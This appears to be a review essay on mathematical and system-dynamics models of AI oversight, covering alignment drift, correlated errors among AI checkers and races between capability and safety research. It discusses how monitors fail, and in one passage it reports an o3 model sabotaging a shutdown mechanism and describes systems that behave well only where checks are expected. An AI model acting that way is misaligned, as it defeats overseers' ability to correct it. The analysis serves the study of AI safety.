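There are reasons to doubt that Rudolph and Repenning's model applies to reviewing AI output. They restrict it to interruptions that people must resolve to survive, usually within minutes or hours, and acknowledge that studies of stress over weeks or months often fail to find the rise and fall in performance that the model depends on. Unlike a flight crew, reviewers of AI output can also approve work without reading it, which keeps the queue short while undetected errors accumulate elsewhere. Reviewers who lose their skill through disuse would reduce capacity further, an effect that neither model includes.

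### How success weakens oversight

The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 prompted a group at MIT to model how NASA's safety effort had weakened over years. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) starts from a few feedback loops. Successful launches raise expectations, which increase the pressure to launch more often. This pressure, together with budget cuts, lowers the priority of safety work. Fixing problems also makes the programme seem safe, so complacency grows and safety work loses still more support. Accidents usually take years to follow, so each cut seems harmless. In the simulation, risk rises unnoticed, falls after an accident renews attention to safety, and then rises again.

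The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case describes the same complacency loop, in which a model's record of good work leads to lighter supervision. In both cases, when no failures are visible, people put less effort into looking for hidden ones.

A larger version of the NASA model combines nine submodels of factors such as launch rate, staff skills, ageing equipment and learning from incidents. The group used it to examine how much work NASA could hand to contractors. In the model, risk barely changed as contracting increased, until NASA no longer had the capacity to integrate the contractors' work and oversee its safety, after which risk escalated. An AI developer that hands more and more work to agents could face a similar threshold, and it could not tell from the uneventful early stages where that threshold lies.

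NASA also asked the group to assess its new Independent Technical Authority, which was meant to keep safety decisions separate from cost and schedule. Dulac and colleagues ran the model 200 times over a simulated 1,000 months, varying the settings for the authority by up to 30% up or down. In more than three quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, although its effectiveness slowly declined as complacency set in. In the rest, it gained influence quickly and then collapsed. Accidents eventually brought more resources for safety, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use them well.

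One cause of collapse was a bottleneck in investigations. When incidents increased, staff at first investigated faster. As the workload kept growing, they cut corners, their corrective actions became less effective, and more incidents followed. Overwhelmed staff then issued many waivers, which allowed flights to continue despite unmet safety requirements. Open investigations increased earlier than waivers did, and the increase in waivers became easy to notice only once risk was already rising fast.

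The three-quarters figure depends on the 30% range and on a baseline that the group derived from accident reports, interviews and Nancy Leveson's long experience with NASA, so it is not the probability that such a body will succeed. The finding that a modest range of settings produces two very different outcomes is more informative, but it also depends on the modellers' choice of loops.

*Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) presents a later model of spacecraft development that draws on interviews with 44 NASA employees. In the simulation, enforcing deadlines aggressively changed the completion time by less than 2% but made the finished system much less safe. Tired staff made more mistakes, and redoing the work used up most of the time saved. Giving safety work a higher priority reduced costs, because good advice early in the design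 meant less rework. The simulation is no evidence that the same holds for AI development, but if it does, the trade-off between speed and oversight is smaller than it appears.

### From harm to regulation

The NASA models treat outside pressure mostly as a cause of weaker safety work. Public pressure can also strengthen oversight, and a system-dynamics model from June 2026 follows that route. WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, describe a project from AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers collaborate on research. Their model has three nested layers:

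- **Reality** contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. Each advance in capability helps produce the next. Safety research benefits from better AI tools too, but it has to control increasingly powerful systems.
- **Perception** contains present harms, such as costs that AI companies impose on the rest of society, and expected future harms from losing control of AI.
- **Response** contains public concern, activism, industry influence and regulation. Regulation feeds back to the bottom layer, where it limits the growth of capabilities.

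Harm leads to regulation in several steps. People must learn of an incident and become aggrieved, their grievance must turn into political pressure, and the pressure must produce rules that somebody enforces. Each step takes time and loses some force. For example, if each of five steps passed on 70% of the force, only about 17% would remain at the end. The team therefore sees particular value in measures that shorten the chain, such as transparency laws that help governments respond to incidents sooner. Some steps could also add force, as when an incident alarms people about what might come next or a politician acts before voters demand it.

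Industry capture is part of the response layer. As the economy comes to depend on AI, companies have more money and more reason to lobby against limits, and the resulting growth deepens the dependence. Voluntary commitments can make binding rules seem unnecessary, and companies can narrow the meaning of "safety" to minor problems. Talk of strategic competition between countries strengthens this loop by crowding out safety as a political aim, while a visible scandal can interrupt the loop.

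A smaller model by the same team isolates the condition for stopping growth that feeds on itself. It compares the rate at which capability accelerates with the rate at which the gap between capability and its limits produces new limits. Two equations reproduce the behaviour they report. Let K be capability and M the strength of the limits on it:

dK/dt = a(K − M)

dM/dt = b(K − M)

The gap K − M changes at the rate (a − b)(K − M). It grows exponentially if a is greater than b and closes if b is greater than a. If a equals b, the gap stays constant and capability grows linearly.

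Capability can still take a long time to level off. Suppose that K starts at 10, M starts at 0 and a is 0.5. Capability then stops at 20 if b is 1, and at 60 if b is 0.6. Regulation that only slightly outpaces development may therefore stop capability from growing only well after it has become dangerous. Losses along the chain from harm to rules reduce b.

The team wrote down causal stories and looked for research that supported or challenged them, but did not estimate the full model's parameters from data. They expressed every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means full artificial general intelligence, at which point many of the model's assumptions fail. The model represents sudden scandals as a smooth incident rate. When the simulation produced an implausible result, the team reconsidered the logic behind it. Users can adjust many of the settings to match their own beliefs.

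WillPetillo and colleagues defend this approach by saying that specifying each link exposed assumptions they had not noticed. They use the simulated curves mainly as a consistency check. This is reasonable, but if a model's builders revise it until the results look plausible, those results cannot be evidence that their sense of what is plausible is correct. The team also left for later a systematic test of how much the results depend on the model's settings.

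### When restoring the old conditions is not enough

In Rudolph and Repenning's simulation of a 120% surge, performance did not recover when arrivals returned to normal after a minute. This is hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Bauer (2026) works out a case in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* in which a temporary loss of insurance permanently removes a legal support for human oversight.

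The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk AI systems. A client cannot tell from a provider's output whether the provider still employs anyone who can. The provider can back up a claim that it does by promising to pay a multiple of the client's loss if the service fails, but the promise is informative only if courts will enforce a large enough multiple. English courts will enforce a payment far above the actual loss only if it protects a legitimate interest. In Bauer's model, that interest is the provider's human capability. Providers maintain this capability only if clients will pay for it, and clients will pay only if the promises are informative. The multiple courts enforce therefore depends on the multiple the market expects them to enforce.

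Let m be the expected multiple and F(m) the share of cases in which a promise of that size would be informative. Courts enforce a multiple of 4 in those cases and only the actual loss in the others, so the average is

D(m) = 1 + 3F(m)

In each period, expectations move halfway from m to D(m). They can settle at 4, where courts enforce the full promise, or at 1, where courts enforce only compensation. A tipping level at 1.77 separates the two.

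Promises are also worthless beyond what the provider could pay. Suppose that providers can pay five times the value of a contract until insurers withdraw cover for generative AI, after which they can pay only 1.5 times. Few promises of that size are informative. The expected multiple falls from 4.00 to 2.51 after one period and drops below 1.77 in the third. If insurers restore cover after one period, the multiple returns to 4.00. If they restore it after twenty, the multiple is 1.00 thirty periods later, even though providers can again pay as much as before. Clients no longer expect courts to enforce large promises, so the promises certify nothing and courts see no interest to protect. A milder shock that leaves providers able to pay at least 1.77 times the contract's value does no permanent damage, however long it lasts.

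A computer-checked proof shows that the trap is irreversible within the model, but does not show that the model describes real courts. Bauer calibrated the numbers from legal sources rather than estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has yet recognised human fallback capability as a legitimate interest. Recovery also becomes possible if expectations fluctuate at random. With moderate fluctuations it takes about 10,000 periods on average, and larger ones shorten the wait. A deliberate change, such as new standard contract terms or an appeal court's remark, could restore the old state much sooner by pushing the expected multiple above 1.77 while cover was available.

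## Alignment as a stock that needs upkeep

The institutional models describe the people who check AI systems but not how well the systems behave. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper from February 2026, connects the two. It treats alignment as a stock on a scale from 0 to 1. The stock falls while AI systems do work that nobody can afford to check, and rises when people steer and correct the systems.

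### What people can afford to check

The model orders all tasks in the economy from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. For task i, the cost to automate is

c_A(i) = i / K

where K combines computing power with reusable knowledge. AI takes over the task when this cost is below the human wage, w. The cost to verify is

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

where t(i) is the time it takes for a mistake to come to light and S is the verifiers' stock of experience. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, whereas a bad venture investment can take years to fail. The wait counts as a cost because somebody remains responsible for the result throughout. People verify a task if the cost is below a budget, B, which is higher when whoever deploys the AI has to pay for its failures.

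Let m_A be the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply enough, and m_H the share that people can afford to verify. The measurability gap is

Δm = m_A − m_H

If AI can do 70% of tasks cheaply and people can afford to verify 30%, the gap is 0.4. The verifiable share, s, is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the gap to widen because K can grow as fast as investment allows, while S grows only through practice. S also shrinks as automation removes the routine work that trains experts. They leave computing power out of the human cost to verify. This is a strong assumption, since better instruments for measuring results would help people find mistakes sooner as well as help AI learn.

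The gap is also an imperfect measure of unchecked work, because it compares two totals. Suppose AI does half of all tasks and people can afford to verify half. The gap is zero even if these are entirely different tasks, in which case nobody checks anything that AI does. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from m_A − s, the tasks that AI does and nobody can afford to verify, but use the gap in their alignment equation as a simpler stand-in.

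### Upkeep against drift

Let τ be alignment, T the share of human time that goes into steering and verifying AI, and η the sensitivity of alignment to the gap. Then

dτ/dt = (1 − τ)T − τηΔm

with a negative gap counting as zero. The first term is upkeep, which achieves less as alignment approaches 1 because there is less left to repair. The second is drift. Where nobody verifies the results, AI systems optimise whatever gets measured, and this gradually departs from what people want.

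Collecting the terms in τ gives dτ/dt = T − τ(T + ηΔm), which is zero at

τ* = T / (T + ηΔm)

This equilibrium is stable. With η = 1 and a gap of 0.4, alignment settles at 0.2 if T is 0.1 and at 0.56 if T is 0.5. Five times the effort therefore buys less than three times the alignment. If oversight stops altogether, alignment decays exponentially:

τ(t) = τ(0)e^(−ηΔm·t)

With the same numbers, it halves every 1.7 units of time, but the model does not define the length of a unit, which could be a month or a decade.

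The level of alignment depends heavily on η. With η = 1 and a gap of 0.4, alignment could not exceed 0.71 even if people spent all their time on oversight. With η = 0.05 and the same gap, it would settle at 0.83 for T = 0.1 and at 0.96 for T = 0.5. Catalini and colleagues do not estimate η, so the equation allows for either a serious problem or a minor one.

### Unverified harmful output

The harm in the model comes from AI work that is both misaligned and unverified. If L is the amount of AI labour in use and s now stands for the verifiable share of that labour, the harmful output is

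X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the output passes the available tests and looks valuable until its faults emerge. In the example where AI does 70% of tasks and people can verify 30%, s is at most 0.3/0.7, or 43%. Harmful output is then 46% of AI labour when alignment is 0.2, and 25% when it is 0.56.

The formula also implies a limit on deployment. If society will tolerate harmful output up to X̄, L must not exceed X̄ / [(1 − τ)(1 − s)]. In the example, raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 allows 1.8 times as much AI labour for the same harm.

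Multiplying the two shares assumes that misalignment is equally common in verified and unverified work, and that verification catches all of it. A system that behaved well wherever it expected a check would concentrate its misbehaviour in unverified work. At an alignment of 0.56, harmful output could then reach 44% of AI labour instead of 25%.

### When AI checks AI

In the model, an AI check costs ξ/K, where ξ is the amount of computation it requires. The cost falls towards zero as K grows, so firms eventually prefer AI checks to paying an expert. Catalini and colleagues expect AI checking to speed up drift because the checker and the worker share blind spots. They therefore multiply η by a correlation penalty, κ, which they assume is much greater than 1.

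With T = 0.5, η = 1 and a gap of 0.4, a penalty of 5 lowers equilibrium alignment from 0.56 to 0.2. Cutting oversight time from 0.5 to 0.1 would have the same effect. But AI checkers also make more tasks feasible to verify, which narrows the gap. If they reduce it from 0.4 to 0.04, drift is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, half its level without AI checkers, and alignment rises to 0.71.

Taken literally, the equations favour AI checking even more. With enough computing power, every task becomes easy to verify, the gap closes, and drift vanishes however large κ is. Catalini and colleagues instead warn of false confidence, in which the verified share looks high while alignment falls. That conclusion holds only if the drift term uses the true gap, which includes all the work that AI checkers approve without being able to judge it. How much work they wrongly approve depends partly on how much their errors overlap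 with the worker's.

### How much models' errors overlap

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that the models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

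Adding more checkers therefore helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

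k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The measured correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli's equivalent figures for people range from 4.0 to 5.8 across three datasets, so human errors also overlap, but less.

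In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer. A majority vote discards correct answers that only a minority of models give. Sending disputed questions to people could make use of those answers, but it would take more human time.

The correlation can be translated into missed errors with a formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

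p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is what two independent models would both miss, and the second is the excess from correlation. The table uses a correlation of 0.25, the value Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' text answers.

| Error rate of each model | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, ρ = 0.25 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 14.3% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1% | 3.3% | 3.3 |
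| 2% | 0.04% | 0.53% | 13 |

The ratio in the last column is the closest measurable counterpart to κ, and it isn't constant. It grows as models become more accurate, even though the number of missed errors falls. The size of the penalty alone therefore doesn't show whether oversight is good or bad.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets. Pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of false claims when they answered in text, compared with 9.1% when simple classifiers, called probes, judged the claims from the models' internal activity. The probes' errors were no less correlated than the text answers' errors, so the improvement came entirely from greater accuracy. Pairs of probes still both accepted about twice as many false claims as they would have if their errors had been independent.

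Using models from different families made little difference to the rate of joint misses. With one kind of probe, the rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, although the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another kind, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A developer would usually gain more from choosing a more accurate checker than from choosing one from a different family, so shared architecture is a smaller part of the problem than Catalini and colleagues suggest.

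Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and both accept the opposite, they must share an error. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test found between 30% and 78% of shared errors in text answers. It cannot detect cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

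None of these studies measures κ. They count joint misses on fixed questions, while κ is the factor by which replacing human checkers with AI speeds up the decline of alignment. Estimating κ would also require knowing how many of the same errors people miss and how much each missed error affects the systems that developers train next.

### Why the core equation cannot run away

In the core equation, τ affects neither T nor Δm. If both stay constant, alignment approaches the same equilibrium from any starting point. If the gap Δm widens from 0.4 to 0.6 with T = 0.5 and η = 1, alignment falls from 0.56 to 0.45 and stays there. Even the largest possible gap, 1, leaves it at 0.33.

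Catalini and colleagues nevertheless describe an economy heading for one of two states. In the "Hollow Economy", measured output grows while people lose control over what AI produces, and in the "Augmented Economy" verification keeps pace. In the core model, these outcomes differ because of policy, such as how much time people devote to oversight, and no tipping level of alignment separates them. The paper does define a critical alignment level, below which an additional AI agent consumes more than it contributes, but crossing this break-even point does not change how alignment evolves.

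The paper's extensions add some balancing feedback from alignment. Harmful output uses up capital that would otherwise have paid for more computing power, which slows the growth of the gap. Firms liable for harm also choose larger verification budgets when alignment is worse. Another extension makes oversight partly self-defeating, because experts' corrections become training data that lets AI take over more tasks. This widens the gap regardless of how well aligned the systems are.

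The same paper gives an earlier version of the alignment equation in which neither upkeep nor drift depends on the current level of τ. With upkeep of 0.3 and drift of 0.4, alignment in this version falls by 0.1 per unit of time until it reaches zero, whereas the core equation with T = 0.3 and the same drift settles at 0.43. The paper offers no evidence for preferring either form, although only the earlier one allows a complete loss of alignment under constant conditions.

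### Closing the loop

Misalignment can weaken oversight if people depend on AI to help them oversee. The paper has no equation for this, but a small change to the core model illustrates it. Suppose that all oversight relies on AI assistance, and that only aligned systems assist properly. Effective oversight is then Tτ instead of T, and

dτ/dt = (1 − τ)Tτ − τηΔm = τ[T(1 − τ) − ηΔm]

The bracket is zero at τ = 1 − ηΔm/T. Once ηΔm reaches T, the only remaining equilibrium is zero.

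| Gap, with T = 0.5 and η = 1 | Alignment, core equation | Alignment, closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0 |

The core equation and the closed loop give similar results when the gap is small. Widening the gap from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers alignment by 0.06 in the core equation but eliminates it in the closed loop.

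The collapse is reversible in principle, because alignment grows again from any level above zero if the gap narrows enough, but recovery can be slow. Suppose the gap widens from 0.4 to 0.6 for 20 units of time and then returns to 0.4. Alignment falls from 0.2 to 0.015 and takes another 25 units to get back to 0.1. In the core equation, by contrast, half of the lost alignment returns in less than one unit.

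Even a little oversight that does not depend on AI changes the result considerably. If a tenth of T works no matter how misaligned the systems are, effective oversight is 0.05 + 0.45τ. At a gap of 0.6, alignment then settles at 0.18 instead of zero. Inside AI companies, where automated monitors do nearly all the checking, the independent share may be much smaller than a tenth, unless people focus their checks where checking matters most.

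If oversight depends more strongly on AI, alignment has a true tipping level. For example, if each check needs two aligned systems, one to review the work and one to review the reviewer, effective oversight is Tτ². With T = 0.5, η = 1 and a gap of only 0.08, alignment then rises to 0.8 if it starts above 0.2 and falls to zero if it starts below 0.2. With a single reviewer, it would settle at 0.84 from any positive starting point. Whether the loop can run away therefore depends on how oversight fails when some of the systems that assist it are misaligned, which the original paper leaves out.

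### Which terms have data behind them

There is some evidence that checking can cost far more than producing. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test in which models write misinformation and an AI agent fact-checks it, the cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, and checking it cost over 20 cents. Across all the models, web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost. More computing power would not directly make those searches cheaper, so the cost of AI checking may fall more slowly than ξ/K implies. However, Catalini and colleagues themselves note that some results, such as mathematical proofs and protein structures, are easier to check than to find.

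The drift term has much weaker support. Catalini and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems misbehaved, including one where OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 7. These results show that misbehaviour occurs and that developers can reduce it, but not that it grows in proportion to the measurability gap. The training experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues comes closer to showing this. Exploitation grew only under the weak grader, which suggests that drift may be small until checking becomes poor enough.

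Exponential decay also needs an interpretation, since a finished model does not change merely because nobody is watching it. Its behaviour can change when it meets new situations, and a population of systems can change as developers train successors on unchecked output. If developers stopped both training and oversight, much of the drift would stop too. The equation does not capture this, because drift in it depends only on the size of the gap, not on how fast new systems replace old ones.

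Published criticism has so far addressed the paper's general approach more than its equations. In issue 447 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2026) called it a "fun paper" but wondered whether it was "theory slop", because parts of the text read as if AI had written them and the economic theory seemed to be there more for show than to support the argument. Clark could not confirm this suspicion and named no specific error. The paper's two different alignment equations partly support the complaint about the theory.

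An interviewer for Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives* objected that tools to help people verify AI would themselves need verifying, and that Catalini's argument might apply mainly to software. Catalini agreed that such tools bring new risks, and proposed managing them with records of failures and near misses, and with rules that make deployers bear the cost. Catalini also replied that the effect appears first in software because feedback is fastest there, and that AI keeps making other fields easier to measure. But easier measurement should also reveal mistakes sooner, which lowers the cost to verify in the paper's formula. Whether the gap widens in those fields then depends on which cost falls faster.

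## The race between capability research and oversight research

In the alignment equation, oversight depends on human time, which people cannot scale up. AI systems can also do oversight research, such as building monitors, designing tests and finding ways to train misbehaviour away. As AI improves, it speeds up both this work and capability research. Which field advances faster depends on how much each gains from extra labour and how quickly the easy ideas in each run out.

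### The research production function

Economists who study growth use an equation that links progress to research labour. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = cA^(1−β)E^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the returns to labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is 0.5, only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, the percentage growth that a given workforce can achieve halves each time A doubles.

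*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assumes that once AI systems do all the research, labour E is proportional to software efficiency A, since software that runs twice as efficiently supports twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ exceeds β, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and A reaches infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues do not expect infinite progress, and take this result as a sign that the equation fails when labour becomes extremely large.

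They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half, and A reaches infinity in the equation after 19 months.

Both values are averages over computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill (2025) made the underlying estimates in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* by comparing the number of published papers, a proxy for research labour, with estimated rates of software progress. The uncertainty is large. An explosion requires λ/β to exceed 1, and only the 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The other two intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

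Ho and Whitfill also calculated a less favourable λ/β of about 0.95 from the growth rates of OpenAI's staffing and spending on computing power. They add that if AI researchers multiply while the computing power for experiments does not, the effective ratio could be a third of any of these estimates, which would put all of them below 1.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the workforce more than doubles progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses a version of the equation in which λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate some of one another's work. When labour and software both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio λ/β. Keeping the same ratio but setting λ = 1 and β = 0.72 would move the explosion from 19 months to about 26. The values λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 are therefore useful for illustration but not for prediction.

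### Adding oversight research

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, mainly study when an explosion would happen and how soon an observer could detect it, but they also add a second research effort. Let S be oversight capability and θ the fixed share of AI labour that works on it. Then

dA/dt = cA^(1−β)[(1−θ)kA]^λ

dS/dt = c_S S^(1−β_S)[θkA]^(λ_S)

where k converts software quality into labour, and oversight research has its own constants c_S, λ_S and β_S. Oversight does not slow capability research here, and misbehaviour does not disrupt oversight, so the model describes a race rather than a feedback loop.

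The theorem applies when λ exceeds β, so that capability explodes. As the explosion approaches, the ratio S/A behaves in one of three ways:

| Exponents | Long-run ratio of oversight to capability |
|---|---|
| λ_S − β_S less than λ − β | goes to zero |
| λ_S − β_S equal to λ − β | approaches a constant that depends on θ |
| λ_S − β_S greater than λ − β | goes to infinity |

To see why, write x for S/A and divide the growth rate of oversight by that of capability. The result is

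M · x^(−β_S) · A^[(λ_S − β_S) − (λ − β)]

where M = c_S(θk)^(λ_S) / (c[(1−θ)k]^λ). The factor x^(−β_S) acts as a balancing loop. When oversight lags, many of its easier ideas are still unused, so it grows faster. If the two differences in exponents are equal, the power of A disappears, and x settles where both growth rates match, at M^(1/β_S). If oversight's difference is smaller, the power of A shrinks towards zero as capability grows. Changing θ changes only M, which is a constant, so no fixed share can offset this decline for ever.

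Oversight can also stall. If λ_S is less than λ − β (0.39 with the illustrative values), S levels off while A goes to infinity.

### How fast the ratio falls

Suppose both kinds of research have λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and the same constant c. The limiting ratio is then [θ/(1−θ)]^1.386. A 10% share for oversight gives about 0.05, a 30% share gives 0.31 and an equal split gives 1. Tripling the share from 10% to 30% multiplies the ratio by about 6.5, because λ is greater than β.

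Now let oversight ideas get harder slightly faster, with β_S = 1.2. The difference λ_S − β_S falls to 0.20, and the ratio goes to zero at any fixed share. The theorem does not say how much capability must grow before this matters, but when λ is the same for both kinds of research, the equations have a simple solution. If A and S both start at 1,

S^(β_S) = 1 + (β_S/β)[θ/(1−θ)]^λ(A^β − 1)

which gives these ratios of oversight to capability:

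| Growth in capability | 10% share, β_S = 1.01 | 30% share, β_S = 1.01 | 10% share, β_S = 1.2 | 30% share, β_S = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 times | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

At a tenfold increase in capability, the share matters much more than the exponent. Even after a thousandfold increase, a 30% share with the harder ideas gives almost three times the ratio of a 10% share with the easier ones, and the two ratios become equal only after a millionfold increase. Li and colleagues caution that the theorem does not prove fixed safety budgets useless. A budget can change how well oversight performs over a finite period and how much time people have to intervene, even if it leaves the limit unchanged. A fixed 30% share would also postpone the explosion from 19 months to 31.

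### What the ratio measures

Li and colleagues say that using S/A to measure whether oversight is adequate is a modelling assumption. Unlike an oversight curve, the theorem does not relate the ratio to the chance of catching misbehaviour, so a ratio of 0.31 could be more than enough or far too low.

The choice of scale can reverse the result. With β_S = 1.2, oversight eventually grows as A^0.84, so S/A goes to zero. If researchers measured oversight by S² instead, it would grow as A^1.68 and its ratio to capability would go to infinity, although the systems would be the same. The limits therefore mean little until researchers tie both scales to something observable.

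The capability scale is also ambiguous because a higher A can mean either more copies of equally capable systems, which adds to the work to check, or more capable systems, which widens the capability gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency and capability separately and finds that research effort is high only when both are high. A model of the oversight race would need the same distinction, because adding monitors may be enough to check more copies, but more capable systems may require better monitors.

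Some models subtract control from capability instead of dividing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a capability–control gap this way and notes that it widens whenever capability grows faster than control. This restates the definition and is, in the paper's words, "not evidence that capabilities are actually outpacing control". Such evidence would require measuring both on a common scale. Whether the gap is widening or narrowing also does not show whether its current size is safe.

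The difference between capability and oversight can also grow while their ratio stays constant. With equal exponents and a 30% share, the ratio stays at 0.31 as capability grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000, but the difference grows from about 690 to 690,000.

### Slowing the explosion

A developer could move a growing share of AI labour out of capability research as AI improves. In a variant by Li and colleagues, the share that remains in capability research falls as A^(−γ), where A starts at 1. The explosion disappears once γ reaches 1 − β/λ, or about 0.28 with the illustrative values. At that threshold, capability grows exponentially, and the share of labour that has left capability research is 47% when A has grown tenfold and 85% when it has grown a thousandfold.

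Oversight can still fall behind even when nearly all labour works on it. In an example from Li and colleagues, capability research has λ = 2 and β = 1, its share of labour is A^(−1/2), and A grows exponentially. The rest of the labour does oversight research, where λ_S = 1 and β_S = 2, so new ideas get harder to find very quickly. If A and S both start at 1, then by the time capability has grown 22,000-fold, more than 99% of labour works on oversight, but oversight has grown only about 210-fold. The ratio of oversight to capability is then below 0.01 and falling toward zero.

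That outcome depends on the exponents in the example. When capability grows exponentially and nearly all labour works on oversight, S grows as A^(λ_S/β_S), so oversight keeps pace if λ_S is at least β_S and falls behind otherwise. This condition is easier to meet than the one during an explosion, where λ_S must exceed β_S by at least 0.39. With λ_S = 1.40 and β_S = 1.2, oversight loses ground at any fixed share of labour but pulls ahead when the growing diversion slows capability growth.

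### Deployment delay

New software adds to the research workforce only after developers have trained, tested and deployed it. To include this, Li and colleagues make today's labour depend on the software of D months ago:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β)[kA(t−D)]^λ

Any fixed delay above zero removes the finite-time explosion. During each period of length D, all progress comes from systems that already existed when the period began. Their number is finite, so that progress is finite.

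Growth can remain extremely fast. If λ exceeds β, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by λ/β every D months. With a three-month delay and the illustrative values, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. A thousandfold improvement would then become millionfold after 6.4 months and trillionfold after another 6.4.

Ord reaches the same conclusion for AI systems that improve in separate generations. If each generation takes at least a minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite improvement. Infinite improvement by a given date would require generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Generations lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, would all fit within two years, but generations lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, would eventually exceed any time limit. Ord considers it highly unlikely that developers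 can make generations arbitrarily short.

A deployment delay (not a delay in correcting misbehaviour) gives people more time, but it does not necessarily help oversight research catch up. If capability and oversight research have the same λ and wait equally long for new systems, the delay slows both equally. Each level of capability is then reached later, but the ratios in the table for that level stay the same.

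### Returns to safety research

The theorem makes λ_S and β_S the most important unknowns, and there are no published estimates of either. There is some evidence that AI labour helps, as Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems working alone beat human experts on a safety research problem. But one success cannot show how fast progress rises with labour or how soon ideas become harder to find.

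Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, the monthly chance of irreversibly losing control of AI. Gan therefore derives a figure from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's worked example, running AI development at full speed for 18 months gives a 75% probability of losing control. Gan interprets another of the group's judgments to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce this to 40%. Together, these probabilities imply that a month of safety research using 5% of a company's computing power cuts all later hazard by about 8%.

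Small errors in this figure could matter a great deal. In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to limit monthly hazard without delaying development by more than a year. Without safety research, the most advanced model would exceed the limit 57-fold, so safety research must halve its hazard 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes about 17 months. Development may last at most 30 months, so no policy can meet both the hazard limit and the deadline if the productivity of safety research is less than 0.57 times the fitted figure.

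The returns to a larger safety budget are equally uncertain. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan assumes that half of the progress made with a 5% share of compute needs no dedicated computing power, and that the rest grows with the square root of the share. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up progress by about a fifth. Going from 10% to 30% makes progress 1.43 times as fast, whereas the same change makes oversight research 4.7 times as fast in the race equations with λ_S = 1.40. Both models assume their rate of return, and whether a bigger budget seems worthwhile depends heavily on which assumption is used.

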